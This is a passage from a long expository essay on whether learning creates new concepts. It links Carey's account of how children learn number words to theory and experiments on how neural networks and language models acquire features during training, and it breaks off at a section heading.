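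Children learn the meanings of number words in stages. Young two-year-olds know what "one" means but treat every other number word as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they understand "two", then "three", then "four". Carey calls children at these stages subset-knowers because they understand only some of the number words they can recite. At about three and a half, they work out how counting gives the size of a set and can then apply this to the other number words they can recite.

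Subset-knowers show the same limits on other tasks. A child who knows only "one" and "two" can't use a number word to estimate the size of a larger set, or say how many things there will be when someone adds one to a set of five. Children who pass one of these tests pass the others too. The tests make quite different demands, so the limit probably lies in the children's understanding of number words.

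### Quinian bootstrapping

Carey's explanation of this change has five steps:

1. The child memorises the count list. At this point "one, two, three, four" means no more than "a, b, c, d" would if the child recited it while pointing at things. The words are placeholders.
2. The child gives the first few words a meaning of their own, separately from counting. "Two" goes with a stored model of two individuals, and it applies to any set whose members the child can pair off with that model.
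3. The child notices a coincidence. Counting a set of three ends on "three", which is also the word the child already uses for sets of that size.
4. This prompts an analogy between moving to the next word in the list and adding one more object to a set.
5. The child extends the analogy to the rest of the list, so that "seven" applies to sets with one more object than "six".

Carey argues that the concept SEVEN is a new primitive, because its meaning comes partly from its place in the count list and the child has not defined it by combining concepts that infants have.

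The analogy in step 4 has attracted the most criticism. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set out an objection by Rey. To see that two things are analogous, Rey argues, a learner must represent what they have in common, but a child who could already do that would have nothing left to learn. Carey replies that some of the novelty arises before the analogy, during the more than a year that the child spends building the two structures, and that the analogy only brings them together.

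Rey also argues that the child must already understand the successor function, which takes every whole number to the next one. Carey answers that the child only needs to notice that two is one more than one and that three is one more than two, which the infant systems allow. The child also learns less than the successor function, namely that adding one object to a set makes the count end on the next word in a short, finite list. About six months later, children connect the count words to approximate magnitudes, and only after that conclude that there is no highest number.

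This reply protects Carey from the charge of circularity but narrows her claim. A four-year-old who can count has acquired concepts of a few exact numbers but not yet the general concept of a whole number.

Other critics complain that nobody has said precisely how bootstrapping works. Beck (2017) calls learning modest if old concepts can fully express the new one, and radical if they cannot. Clatterbuck and Gentry adopt these terms. Bootstrapping is radical only if the child's earlier concepts, including logical ones, are too weak to define the numbers. Carey admits that psychologists know very little about toddlers' logical abilities. If these turned out to be strong enough to express arithmetic, she would withdraw the claim that learning to count adds expressive power.

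### Learning to count by combining concepts

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) showed with a computer model that a learner with strong enough logic could do it. By Carey's account, the model receives sets of one to ten objects, each with the right number word, and small numbers come up most often, as they do in parents' speech. It builds hypotheses from 15 primitives, which include concepts for sets of one, two, three and four, an operation that removes objects from a set, and another that gives the next word in the count list. It uses Bayes' rule to choose among them and favours short hypotheses. After considering more than 11,000, it arrives at this rule:

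- If the set has one object, answer "one".
- Otherwise, remove an object, apply this same rule to the rest, and answer with the word that follows the result.

For three objects, the rule removes one, then another, leaving a single object, for which the answer is "one". The answer for two objects is therefore "two", and for three it is "three".

Like children, the model learns the first three or four words one at a time and then acquires the general rule. It was built with primitives that could already express the rule, so it gains a new composition of them. So learning in stages, even when it ends in a sudden general ability, is not enough to show a discontinuity of Carey's kind. Stages also appear in far simpler learners, such as networks whose layers only take weighted sums.

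Carey doubts that children learn this way. Nobody has shown that three-year-olds have the model's logical tools. She also cites Rips and colleagues, who pointed out that the model does not explain why a learner would consider only these 15 primitives. Children know many other things about number, and adding those to the primitives would enormously increase the number of hypotheses.

Her most striking counterexample is Alex, an African grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg for some thirty years. Alex had learned to use the words "one" to "six" for sets and for plastic numerals, but nobody had taught him to count. He spent about a year learning to name the numerals 7 and 8, then learned in a few hours of further training that 7 is a bigger number than 6, and 8 bigger than 7. When an experimenter then showed him seven objects for the first time and asked how many there were, he gave the word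 for seven. In 11 of 12 trials, he also correctly named the colour of the set that had a given number of objects.

Alex had never heard either word applied to a set, and nothing he had learned ruled out 7 meaning "twenty". Carey attributes his guess to experience, since every number word he knew had fitted into a series that went up by one. Rey uses Goodman's puzzle about induction to ask why children don't suppose that the count list starts again after six. Carey gives a similar answer, that the structures a child is aligning suggest only a few possibilities. Alex's case is good evidence that an animal can make this kind of leap without a count list or feedback. But it comes from a single, exceptionally trained bird, and it doesn't show what his brain computed.

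### Changing the space or the language

Clatterbuck and Gentry give up the assumption that concepts are like words. They start from Quine's suggestion that a learner has an innate similarity space, in which yellow lies closer to orange than to blue. To learn the word "yellow", a child only has to find the edges of a region in that space. This requires some constraint, for instance that regions must be convex, meaning that anything between two members of a category also belongs to it. But a learner restricted to convex regions of a perceptual space could learn only simple perceptual categories, which is a new form of Fodor's problem. Clatterbuck and Gentry propose that learning also transforms the space, and they model this with algorithms from data analysis and machine learning.

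XOR illustrates why such a change would matter. On a plane with axes a and b, the midpoint between the two cases where XOR is 1 is also the midpoint between the two cases where it is 0, so no two separate convex regions can hold the two categories. When the hidden unit h is added as a third axis, the midpoints no longer coincide and a flat boundary can divide the categories. The new space therefore has more expressive power than the old one.

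In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of an inner language but allow it to grow. They treat a person's understanding of other minds as a small programming language, and use a real one called memo, which has special commands such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". For a three-year-old, they propose "memo-junior", which lacks "thinks".

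They apply both to a classic experiment. A child looks inside a sweet box, finds a pencil, and then predicts what a friend who hasn't looked will expect to find. In memo, a programmer can write that the friend thinks the box contains sweets. In memo-junior, the closest available program gives the friend the child's own knowledge of the contents, so it predicts "a pencil", as three-year-olds do. Memo-junior can still represent someone whose desires differ from the child's, which young children also understand.

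Every memo-junior program is a valid memo program, but some memo programs have no translation into memo-junior. This is about as precise as a statement of Carey's test could be. The example assumes that three-year-olds fail because they cannot represent false beliefs, which Chandra and colleagues stipulate for the sake of argument. They also only sketch how a child acquires "thinks". The child might try out the new command and keep it because it helps predict people's behaviour better. A follower of Fodor would ask where the candidate command came from. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the child might pick it up from language, or might name a pattern that recurs in simpler programs. The second suggestion is chunking again, which adds expressive power only for a mind with limited resources.

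### Words whose meaning comes from their role

Before training, a language model's vector for each word is random. Any meaning the word has for the model must come from how the model learns to use it, so the words look rather like Carey's placeholders.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a theory of meaning that fits this comparison. It responds to Bender and Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on people's conversations on land. The octopus could not pick out a coconut, and Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text does not acquire meanings. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a concept's meaning depends largely on its role among other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that somebody will deliver it, and it would still be a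 stamp if it were made of glass or were a barcode. On this view, an object's appearance is one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus can lack that part and still acquire some meaning.

They extend the point to logic. A symbol means AND only if it combines with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE in the right way, and a network might learn states that interact like this even if it did not start with them. Researchers therefore cannot determine a model's concepts from its architecture or its training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

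Children and scientists use placeholders in a similar way. Clatterbuck and Gentry quote the philosopher Ned Block, who remembered learning in a physics course how "force", "mass" and "acceleration" relate to one another before he could define any of them. Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun did to move the planets, and used analogies with light and magnetism to work out what it was. A language model could likewise learn that "seven" follows "six" before it can use either word to determine a quantity.

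The comparison fails at the next step, because a child's count words gain their meaning by connecting with a system for tracking objects that the child had before learning any words. A model trained only on text starts with no such system, so it must learn both sides of any analogy from the same data. It might still learn the order of number words from some texts and facts about quantities from others, and join them later. Researchers could check this by comparing checkpoints.

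*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to add new words to a finished model. The method freezes all the existing weights and trains only the new words' vectors, until each word makes the model's answers fit a chosen concept. Since the rest of the network stays the same, a new word can only trigger what the network could already compute from a suitable input. It works more like a name for an existing ability than like a placeholder that helps to build a new one.

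### Tests on language models

No known study demonstrates a Carey-style discontinuity in a language model. Such a study would have to describe what a model can represent at an early checkpoint, show that it fails different tasks in the same way, and find a later checkpoint that passes them all. It would also have to rule out that the model had merely combined existing representations.

Most developmental tests of language models do not follow the models through training. *CogLM* (2024), a set of tasks based on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops, placed GPT-4 at the level of 20-year-old humans, but it compared finished models and left the study of training stages for future work. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) recommends testing models at regular intervals during pretraining and notes that researchers often overlook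 this. Tasks for such testing are becoming available, including *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which adapts classic experiments with infants and children for models trained on the kind of language children hear.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which small models learn words helps predict the age at which children learn them. The models' learning order did not improve on predictions from each word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class. The researchers also trained models on the language individual children had heard and compared the results with vocabulary reports for 20 children. These models had a slight advantage in predicting which words a child could say, but word frequency alone did slightly better, and the advantage reversed once the researchers took frequency into account. Even a close match in order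 would have been weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since children and models both encounter common words more often.

Other researchers have looked for the distinction psychologists draw between principled and statistical properties. Planes have both wings and passengers, but only the wings seem to be part of what it is to be a plane, so having wings is a principled property and having passengers is a statistical one. "Planes have wings" and "planes have passengers" have the same grammar, and the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and others have argued that nobody could learn the distinction from associations.

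Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested this with 208 sentences, in work that they first presented in 2024. They asked 84 people to rate each statement from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), both on its own and with a "because" clause:

| Statement | Alone | With "because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
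| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

People's "because" ratings distinguished principled from statistical properties even after Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each property is. For six older models, such as BERT and GPT-2, they measured how similar the model's vector for the thing was to its vector for the property. These similarities also distinguished the two kinds of property, but the difference largely disappeared with the same control. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly. With the control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two kinds, while GPT-4's still distinguished them clearly.

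GPT-4's success is evidence that a system can learn the distinction from text, though such a large network may not be the kind of associative learner Prasada had in mind. It doesn't show when or how GPT-4 learned the distinction. GPT-4 differs from the older models in size, training data and post-training. Hu and colleagues also measured the older models differently, and some of them might have done better if they could have been questioned directly.

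The ability is no longer unusual. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models, some with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every model rated properties like laying eggs (for ducks) as more characteristic of the kind than properties like having radios (for cars). In almost every model, how characteristic a property was also affected whether the model accepted a general statement about it, even after accounting for how common the property was and how well it distinguished the kind. Shifting the internal activations of the six smallest models along a direction for each factor studied moved their judgments as predicted. This suggests the models encode such factors as explicit variables. Earlier checkpoints of the same models could show whether the variables appeared together or one by one.

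The experiment closest to Carey's question is about zero. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) trained small language models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with the digits 1 to 9, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20. The study then tested the models on problems that involved zero as a number, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. None of the models learned to solve them, however long training continued, and two larger models with a billion parameters also failed.

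A few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems involved zero, a model that had first learned English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, pretraining on English roughly halved the number of examples a model needed. Zeng and colleagues connect this with Carey's idea that language helps children reach new concepts. They removed mathematical symbols from the English text but turned most numerals into words such as "one hundred", so the models could have learned a good deal about number words during pretraining. The experiment doesn't show which part of the models' knowledge of English helped.

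The models may also have failed for a reason that isn't specific to zero. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other digits left out in turn, and nine was also very hard, while digits in the middle of the range were easier. In base 8, the hardest digits were zero and seven. The models seem to have filled gaps between familiar digits better than they extended the range at either end. A learner that can subtract could define zero as 3 − 3, which makes it a modest concept in Beck's sense, so the models failed to take a step that even Fodor's 1975 argument allows.

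## What theory says training can change in a fixed network

Training cannot enlarge a network's function class, the set of functions f(x; θ) that the network can compute from an input x under different settings of its weights θ. But it can greatly change what each hidden layer computes, and therefore what later layers can use. For simplified networks, theorists have worked out how far training moves the hidden layers from their random starting point and in what order they learn. The results range from networks whose features barely change to networks that develop their working parts one at a time.

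### Lazy training

Suppose that training moves the weights only slightly from their initial values θ₀. The first-order expansion from calculus then gives a good approximation to the network's output:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the output for x. These entries depend only on x and the random starting weights, so they act as fixed features of the input during training. The weight changes θ − θ₀ determine how much of each feature to add. In this regime, which theorists call lazy training, the network learns a weighted sum of features that it had before it saw any data.

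*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derive the same result from the way errors spread between examples. An error on a training example x′ changes the output for another input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar the gradients of the network's output are for two inputs. In the lazy limit, the kernel keeps its initial value, so changes inside the network during training don't affect how learning proceeds. The lectures comment that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

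A network with only two weights can be lazy or not, depending on its initial weights. Let a be the weight from the input x to a single hidden unit and b the weight from that unit to the output, so that the output is abx. Suppose the correct output is x, which requires ab = 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) point out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in this network, which makes it easy to work out where training ends.

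- If a = 10 and b = 0, the expansion predicts that b will rise to 0.1 and a will stay put. Training actually ends at about a = 10.0005 and b = 0.1. The hidden unit's response to x has changed by 0.005%.
- If a and b both start at about 0.03, the expansion predicts that each will rise by almost 16, which would make the output about 250x. Training actually ends at a = b = 1, and the hidden unit responds about 32 times as strongly as before.

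In the second case, rich training, the features themselves change. A hidden unit with one input can only become more or less sensitive to that input, but a unit with many inputs can also change the direction of its weights and so respond to a different property.

Lazy training can still be powerful. A very wide random network has so many features that some weighted sum of them fits the training data exactly, so it could learn XOR without changing what its hidden units compute. The network produces a new output, but its hidden layers gain no new explicit variable. This is as close as a neural network comes to Fodor's picture of a learner that only chooses among resources it already has. Some theorists think this picture understates what lazy networks learn. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that the hidden layer of a lazy network with only one such layer stays random and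 fixed, but proposes another definition of features under which the network's features do change.

### What makes training lazy or rich, and which one language models do

Large initial weights favour lazy training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) adds two other properties of the initial weights that matter: their relative size across layers, as in the two-weight example, and their rank, meaning the number of independent directions they use. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) also lists the learning rate as a factor. Large steps can move the weights out of the region where the first-order expansion holds.

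The effect of width depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose N hidden units each feed the output through a factor of 1/√N. Each unit then has to change only by an amount of order 1/√N for their combined effect to be large enough, so no single unit changes noticeably in a very wide network. If the factor is 1/N instead, each unit has to change by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows. Theorists call this the mean-field regime, where even an infinitely wide network can learn features.

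Most theory of either regime fits language models poorly. According to *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), systematic studies typically assume far more parameters than training samples, whereas language models usually have far fewer parameters than training tokens. The best evidence about which regime applies comes from studying real models.

The evidence points to rich training, at least early on. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to many checkpoints at once. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, most features turned until they were nearly orthogonal to their earlier directions. They then turned more gradually. This could not happen under lazy training, where features stay frozen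 at their initial values. However, Ge and colleagues did not set out to test for lazy training, and their method relies on the assumption that the directions it matches across checkpoints represent the same thing. Because the features turned slowly after step 1,000, it is also unclear how rich training was over the remaining 99% of steps.

Engineers treat laziness as a fault to avoid. *Don't be lazy* (2025) tested CompleteP, a rule for scaling the weights and updates of deep transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. CompleteP used about 34% less computation than an earlier rule, μP, in a 179-layer model and about 12% less in a 32-layer model. This is only indirect evidence about features, because a scaling rule can improve training in other ways.

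*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) uses a theory that starts from the initial kernel to bound how fast a transformer's error falls as training computation increases. It acknowledges that learning could be faster than this bound if the kernel changes to fit the task, and that a full theory would need an equation for how the kernel evolves. No such equation exists yet for realistic language models, and exact results for rich training come from much simpler networks.

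### Stages from smooth descent

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the case of a linear network with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. For an input x, the network's output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of weights into and out of the hidden layer. A network with a single matrix W can compute the same functions by setting W = W₂W₁, so the hidden layer adds no expressive power, but it does change how the network learns.

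The training data enter the calculation through the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, splits these correlations into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One strong mode separates the animals from the plants and predicts which of them can move. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

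If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode learns independently and behaves like the two-weight network, with a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it. In suitable units of time, gradient descent changes them at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny both grow slowly, however large the error is. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

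du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u grows almost exponentially, and it levels off as it approaches s. If it starts at a small value ε, its whole course is

u(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/ε)

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The network has learned half of the mode (u = s/2) after about (1/2s) ln(s/ε), and getting to within ε of the full strength takes about twice as long.

For ε = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches half strength at ln(3,000)/6 ≈ 1.3 time units, and a mode with s = 1 at ln(1,000)/2 ≈ 3.5. The error in the last column is half the sum of the squared gaps, (3 − u)² for the strong mode and (1 − u)² for the weak one:

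| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At time 2 the network has learned almost all of the strong mode and almost none of the weak one. Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. If ε is one millionth, the strong mode is 90% complete at about 2.9 time units and the weak one does not reach 10% until about 5.8, and the error barely changes in between. As ε shrinks, the wait before each mode is learned gets longer, but the climb from 10% to 90% takes the same time, so it looks more and more like a jump even though neither the learning rule nor the data changes suddenly.

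The network with a single table W learns all modes at the same rate, and each is half learned after about 0.7 time units, regardless of its strength. Only the deeper network learns in stages, although both networks can represent the same functions and reach the same final solution.

In Saxe and colleagues' 2018 account, this explains why such a network learns broad categories before narrow ones, as children tend to. Broad distinctions account for more of the correlations, so they have stronger modes. The network also makes characteristic errors as it learns. After it has learned what animals have in common but before it can tell birds from fish, its estimate that a salmon can fly temporarily rises, even though no training example shows a salmon flying.

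The network gains no expressive power, though these changes may look like a discontinuity of Carey's sort. It may not even gain an explicit variable. Training enlarges the hidden layer's distinction between animals and plants from almost nothing to full size, which lets it influence the output. But if the layer is wide enough, a sufficiently precise linear probe could have read that distinction from the random initial activations.

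The solution depends on convenient assumptions about the inputs and starting weights. In simulations that started from small random weights, the curves were still a reasonable approximation for both linear networks and a nonlinear one on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warned in 2013 that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

### Extensions to nonlinear networks and attention

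The plateaus occur near saddle points, which are weight settings where the error is flat but not at a minimum. At one such point all weights are zero, and at another the network has learned the strong mode but the weak one is still at zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) show in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that many kinds of network have a series of these points. Whenever a narrow network has a flat point, a wider network of the same design has flat points at which it computes the same function. A wide network can therefore behave for a while like a network with one unit, then two, and so on, where a unit is an ordinary hidden unit in some designs and an attention head in others.

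A transition in a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum, is a better candidate for new expressive power than anything in the linear case. Each additional working unit lets the network's function bend in one more place. After a transition, the network may compute a function that no combination of the previously working units could produce, if units with identical behaviour count as one. In Rey's terms, this is a gain in functioning expressive power.

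Zhang and colleagues find that the stages have different causes in two kinds of network. In linear networks, their timing depends on the data, because stronger modes grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, it depends on the random initialization. Each head there grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, as in dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 after 499 time units, when the second has only reached about 0.002. Random differences at the start therefore determine which head learns the first part of the task.

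The two causes lead to different predictions, and simulations agreed with them. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in simplified attention because the largest starting values lie closer together. Adding hidden units to a linear network makes little difference. Giving all modes the same strength removes every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortens the plateaus in attention. Networks that start with large random weights generally show no stages, and networks with tanh units, another common type, probably don't either. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model in which the weights that determine where attention goes stay close to zero throughout the first stage, while other weights settle into a simple pattern.

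Later results make it harder to interpret each drop in error as the network learning one feature. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. If the first r layers start with weights of size ε, the plateau's length does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. With four such layers, making the weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred times longer. They also show that if the network has a single output, all the features it has to learn start growing together at the end of this plateau, in fixed proportions. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so this result does not rule out that it learns features in separate stages.

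The order of learning also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update to be equally large in all directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that, with a simplified version of Muon, a linear network learns all its modes at the same speed, and simplified attention learns all its heads at once.

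The choice of optimizer can affect what a network ends up representing. In one experiment, a network had seven input channels, each encoding the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven output channels. The task was the same for all 49 combinations of channels, but the network trained on only 14 of them. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it also answered correctly on the combinations it had never seen, and its shared hidden layer settled into roughly four dimensions, as many as the task needs. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 combinations perfectly but failed on the rest. The architecture, data and measure of error were identical, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent acquired a representation that all channels could share, which is the kind of reusable part a new composition requires.

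Whether training finds a combination also depends on whether its parts are useful on their own. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this with a quantity called the leap. If a network receives d inputs that are each +1 or −1 and has to learn the product x₁x₂x₃, no single input or pair of inputs helps to predict it. The network has to discover all three at once, so the leap is 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but lets the network find the inputs one by one, so its leap is 1. The paper conjectures that training time grows roughly like d² when the leap is 1 or 2, and like d to the power of the leap when it is larger. With 1,000 inputs, d² is a million and d³ is a billion. The conjecture has been proved only for certain functions and two-layer networks, but it would mean that a network can be able to represent a function and still take too long to learn it in practice,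 unless the data let it learn the function in stages.

None of this amounts to a theory of how language models learn. Proving that a deep network moves from saddle to saddle throughout training remains an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also says the connection to realistic transformers is not yet fully established. It describes experiments in which gradual changes in many attention heads added up to a sharp change in the whole model, so a saddle point isn't needed to explain a sudden improvement.

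### How much a random network already contains

In lazy training, a network keeps its initial features and learns how to weight them. A stronger version of the selection view is that random networks already contain whole working mechanisms, and training only uncovers them.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is the best-known support for the idea that training selects structure already present in a random network. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that a large random network contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, match the accuracy of the trained full network. Two other groups later found subnetworks that need no training, called strong lottery tickets. As Zhong and Andreas (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, deleting the right connections from an untrained network can leave one that performs about as well as a fully trained network.

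Strong tickets exist largely because there are so many subnetworks to choose from. Ten random weights have 1,023 non-empty subsets, enough that the sum of one of them will usually be close to any moderate target value. In 2020 Malach and colleagues proved that, for any given smaller network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. The random network therefore contains solutions to tasks nobody has thought of, and equally good approximations to useless functions. The information about which connections to keep has to come from the data, and for a million connections it can be as much as a million bits. Strong tickets show that a network can learn without changing the values of its weights, but they don't show that it represented the solution beforehand, and by Harding's criterion of use it didn't.

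In a more restrictive test, Zhong and Andreas froze the internal layers of randomly initialized transformers and trained only the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a vector, and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into predictions. If such a network learns a task, its random layers must already be able to carry out the computation, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

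The main experiments used two-layer transformers on four tasks. One was addition modulo 199, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 199. In another, the network read up to 30 pairs of markers and values and had to recall the value that went with one marker. The others were adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts, where width is the number of dimensions in the network's internal vectors:

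| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Recalling a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random transformers solved every task, even though training changed only a small share of their parameters. On the parentheses task, it adjusted about 90,000 parameters and left 25 million at their random values. The wide, fully trained network scored lower on that task, probably because of poorly chosen training settings. A fully trained LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, got only 53% on ten-digit addition. So the transformer architecture, even with random weights, provides much of what these tasks need.

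In the recall task, the random layers also used a pattern that researchers had already seen in fully trained models. One attention head linked each value to its marker, and a second used that link to find the answer.

Training the embedding and unembedding did more than select what to read out of the random layers. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, accuracy on new modular addition problems was 0.4%, no better than guessing, and accuracy on ten-digit addition was 27%. The networks needed trained embeddings, which for modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do. This circular arrangement is a new explicit variable, because the initial random vectors placed the 199 numbers in no particular order. The random layers provided a way to compute with it.

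Random transformers did much worse than fully trained ones on tasks that demand more storage. When trained to memorise 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained network of width 128 got 80.5% right, while one with random layers got 4.5%. Even per trained parameter, the network with random layers stored only about a seventh as much information. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32 with 0.7 million. The random transformer's own stories were mostly grammatical and stayed roughly on topic, but they made little sense. Random transformers with four layers did slightly worse than those with two.

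The researchers traced these failures to the number of dimensions a task requires. Trained embeddings steer the activations into a small part of the space where the random layers happen to compute something useful. To test this, they had random transformers of width 512 imitate other small transformers. The random transformers imitated very narrow targets well, but the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Random layers seem able to carry out only computations that fit into a few dimensions, and full training removes that restriction.

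Experiments by Zhong and Andreas show that a usable mechanism for adding or recalling is available at the start. The appearance of such an ability is therefore weaker evidence that training built all of it. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the mechanisms they found or builds different ones, so a trained language model could still have acquired its mechanism another way.

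### One pass and many

The function class also has limits that training cannot remove. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass lies in a class called TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose size grows only moderately, and whose components can count how many of their inputs are on. A transformer that must answer in one pass is therefore not universal in Rule and Piantadosi's sense.

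Many calculations that people find easy seem to lie outside this class. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE and someone keeps swapping two of them. Swapping the first and second gives BACDE, and then swapping the second and fifth gives BECDA. Each swap is easy, but its result depends on the swaps before it. No fixed transformer can work out the final order in one pass for swap lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

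The limit changes if the model may write before it answers. It can write the order of the cups after the first swap, read it back as part of its input, apply the second swap, and so on. Each pass then handles only one swap, and the text stores the current order. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that, for slightly generalised transformers, the gain depends on the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only like the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any system with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it can grow like any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as efficiently solvable.

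A model that learns to write intermediate steps gains expressive power, in the strict sense, over what its architecture can compute in one pass, but not over the same architecture running repeatedly on its own output, because that architecture already allowed weights that use intermediate tokens well. These theorems only establish that suitable weights exist, and a checkpoint that writes irrelevant text does not benefit. In practice, the gain comes when training teaches the model to write down the right intermediate results and use them.

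A language model that writes down intermediate results is like Rule and Piantadosi's mind that can combine only five symbols at once, except that the model gets its extra storage from the text it writes. It may have quite little to learn. If a model can already apply one swap reliably, it can handle a hundred by learning to write down the order after each swap and start the next one from there, without any new operation.

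## Small models in which a new mechanism can be watched forming

Researchers can test ideas about how networks learn in models small enough to examine in detail. They know all the training data, can often work out from the weights how the model computes its answers, and can repeat every measurement on the randomly initialized network before training.

Comparing a trained network with a random one can change the conclusion. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. An encoder read the digits of n and a decoder wrote the digits of the result. A linear probe on the trained encoder perfectly recovered the remainder of n after division by 8, but it did just as well on a random encoder, because the numbers were in base 8, where this remainder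 is the last digit. The first digit of the result depends on several digits of n, and the probe recovered it better from the trained encoder than from the random one, however many labelled examples it had.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez then froze each encoder and trained a new decoder on top of it. With 1,000 training numbers, the new decoder reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one. With 50,000, accuracy was the same on both encoders. Training had therefore made new variables explicit, but they helped the new decoder only when data were scarce. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, the trained encoder possessed more of the solution, because the decoder needed less outside information to complete it.

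### How a small transformer adds

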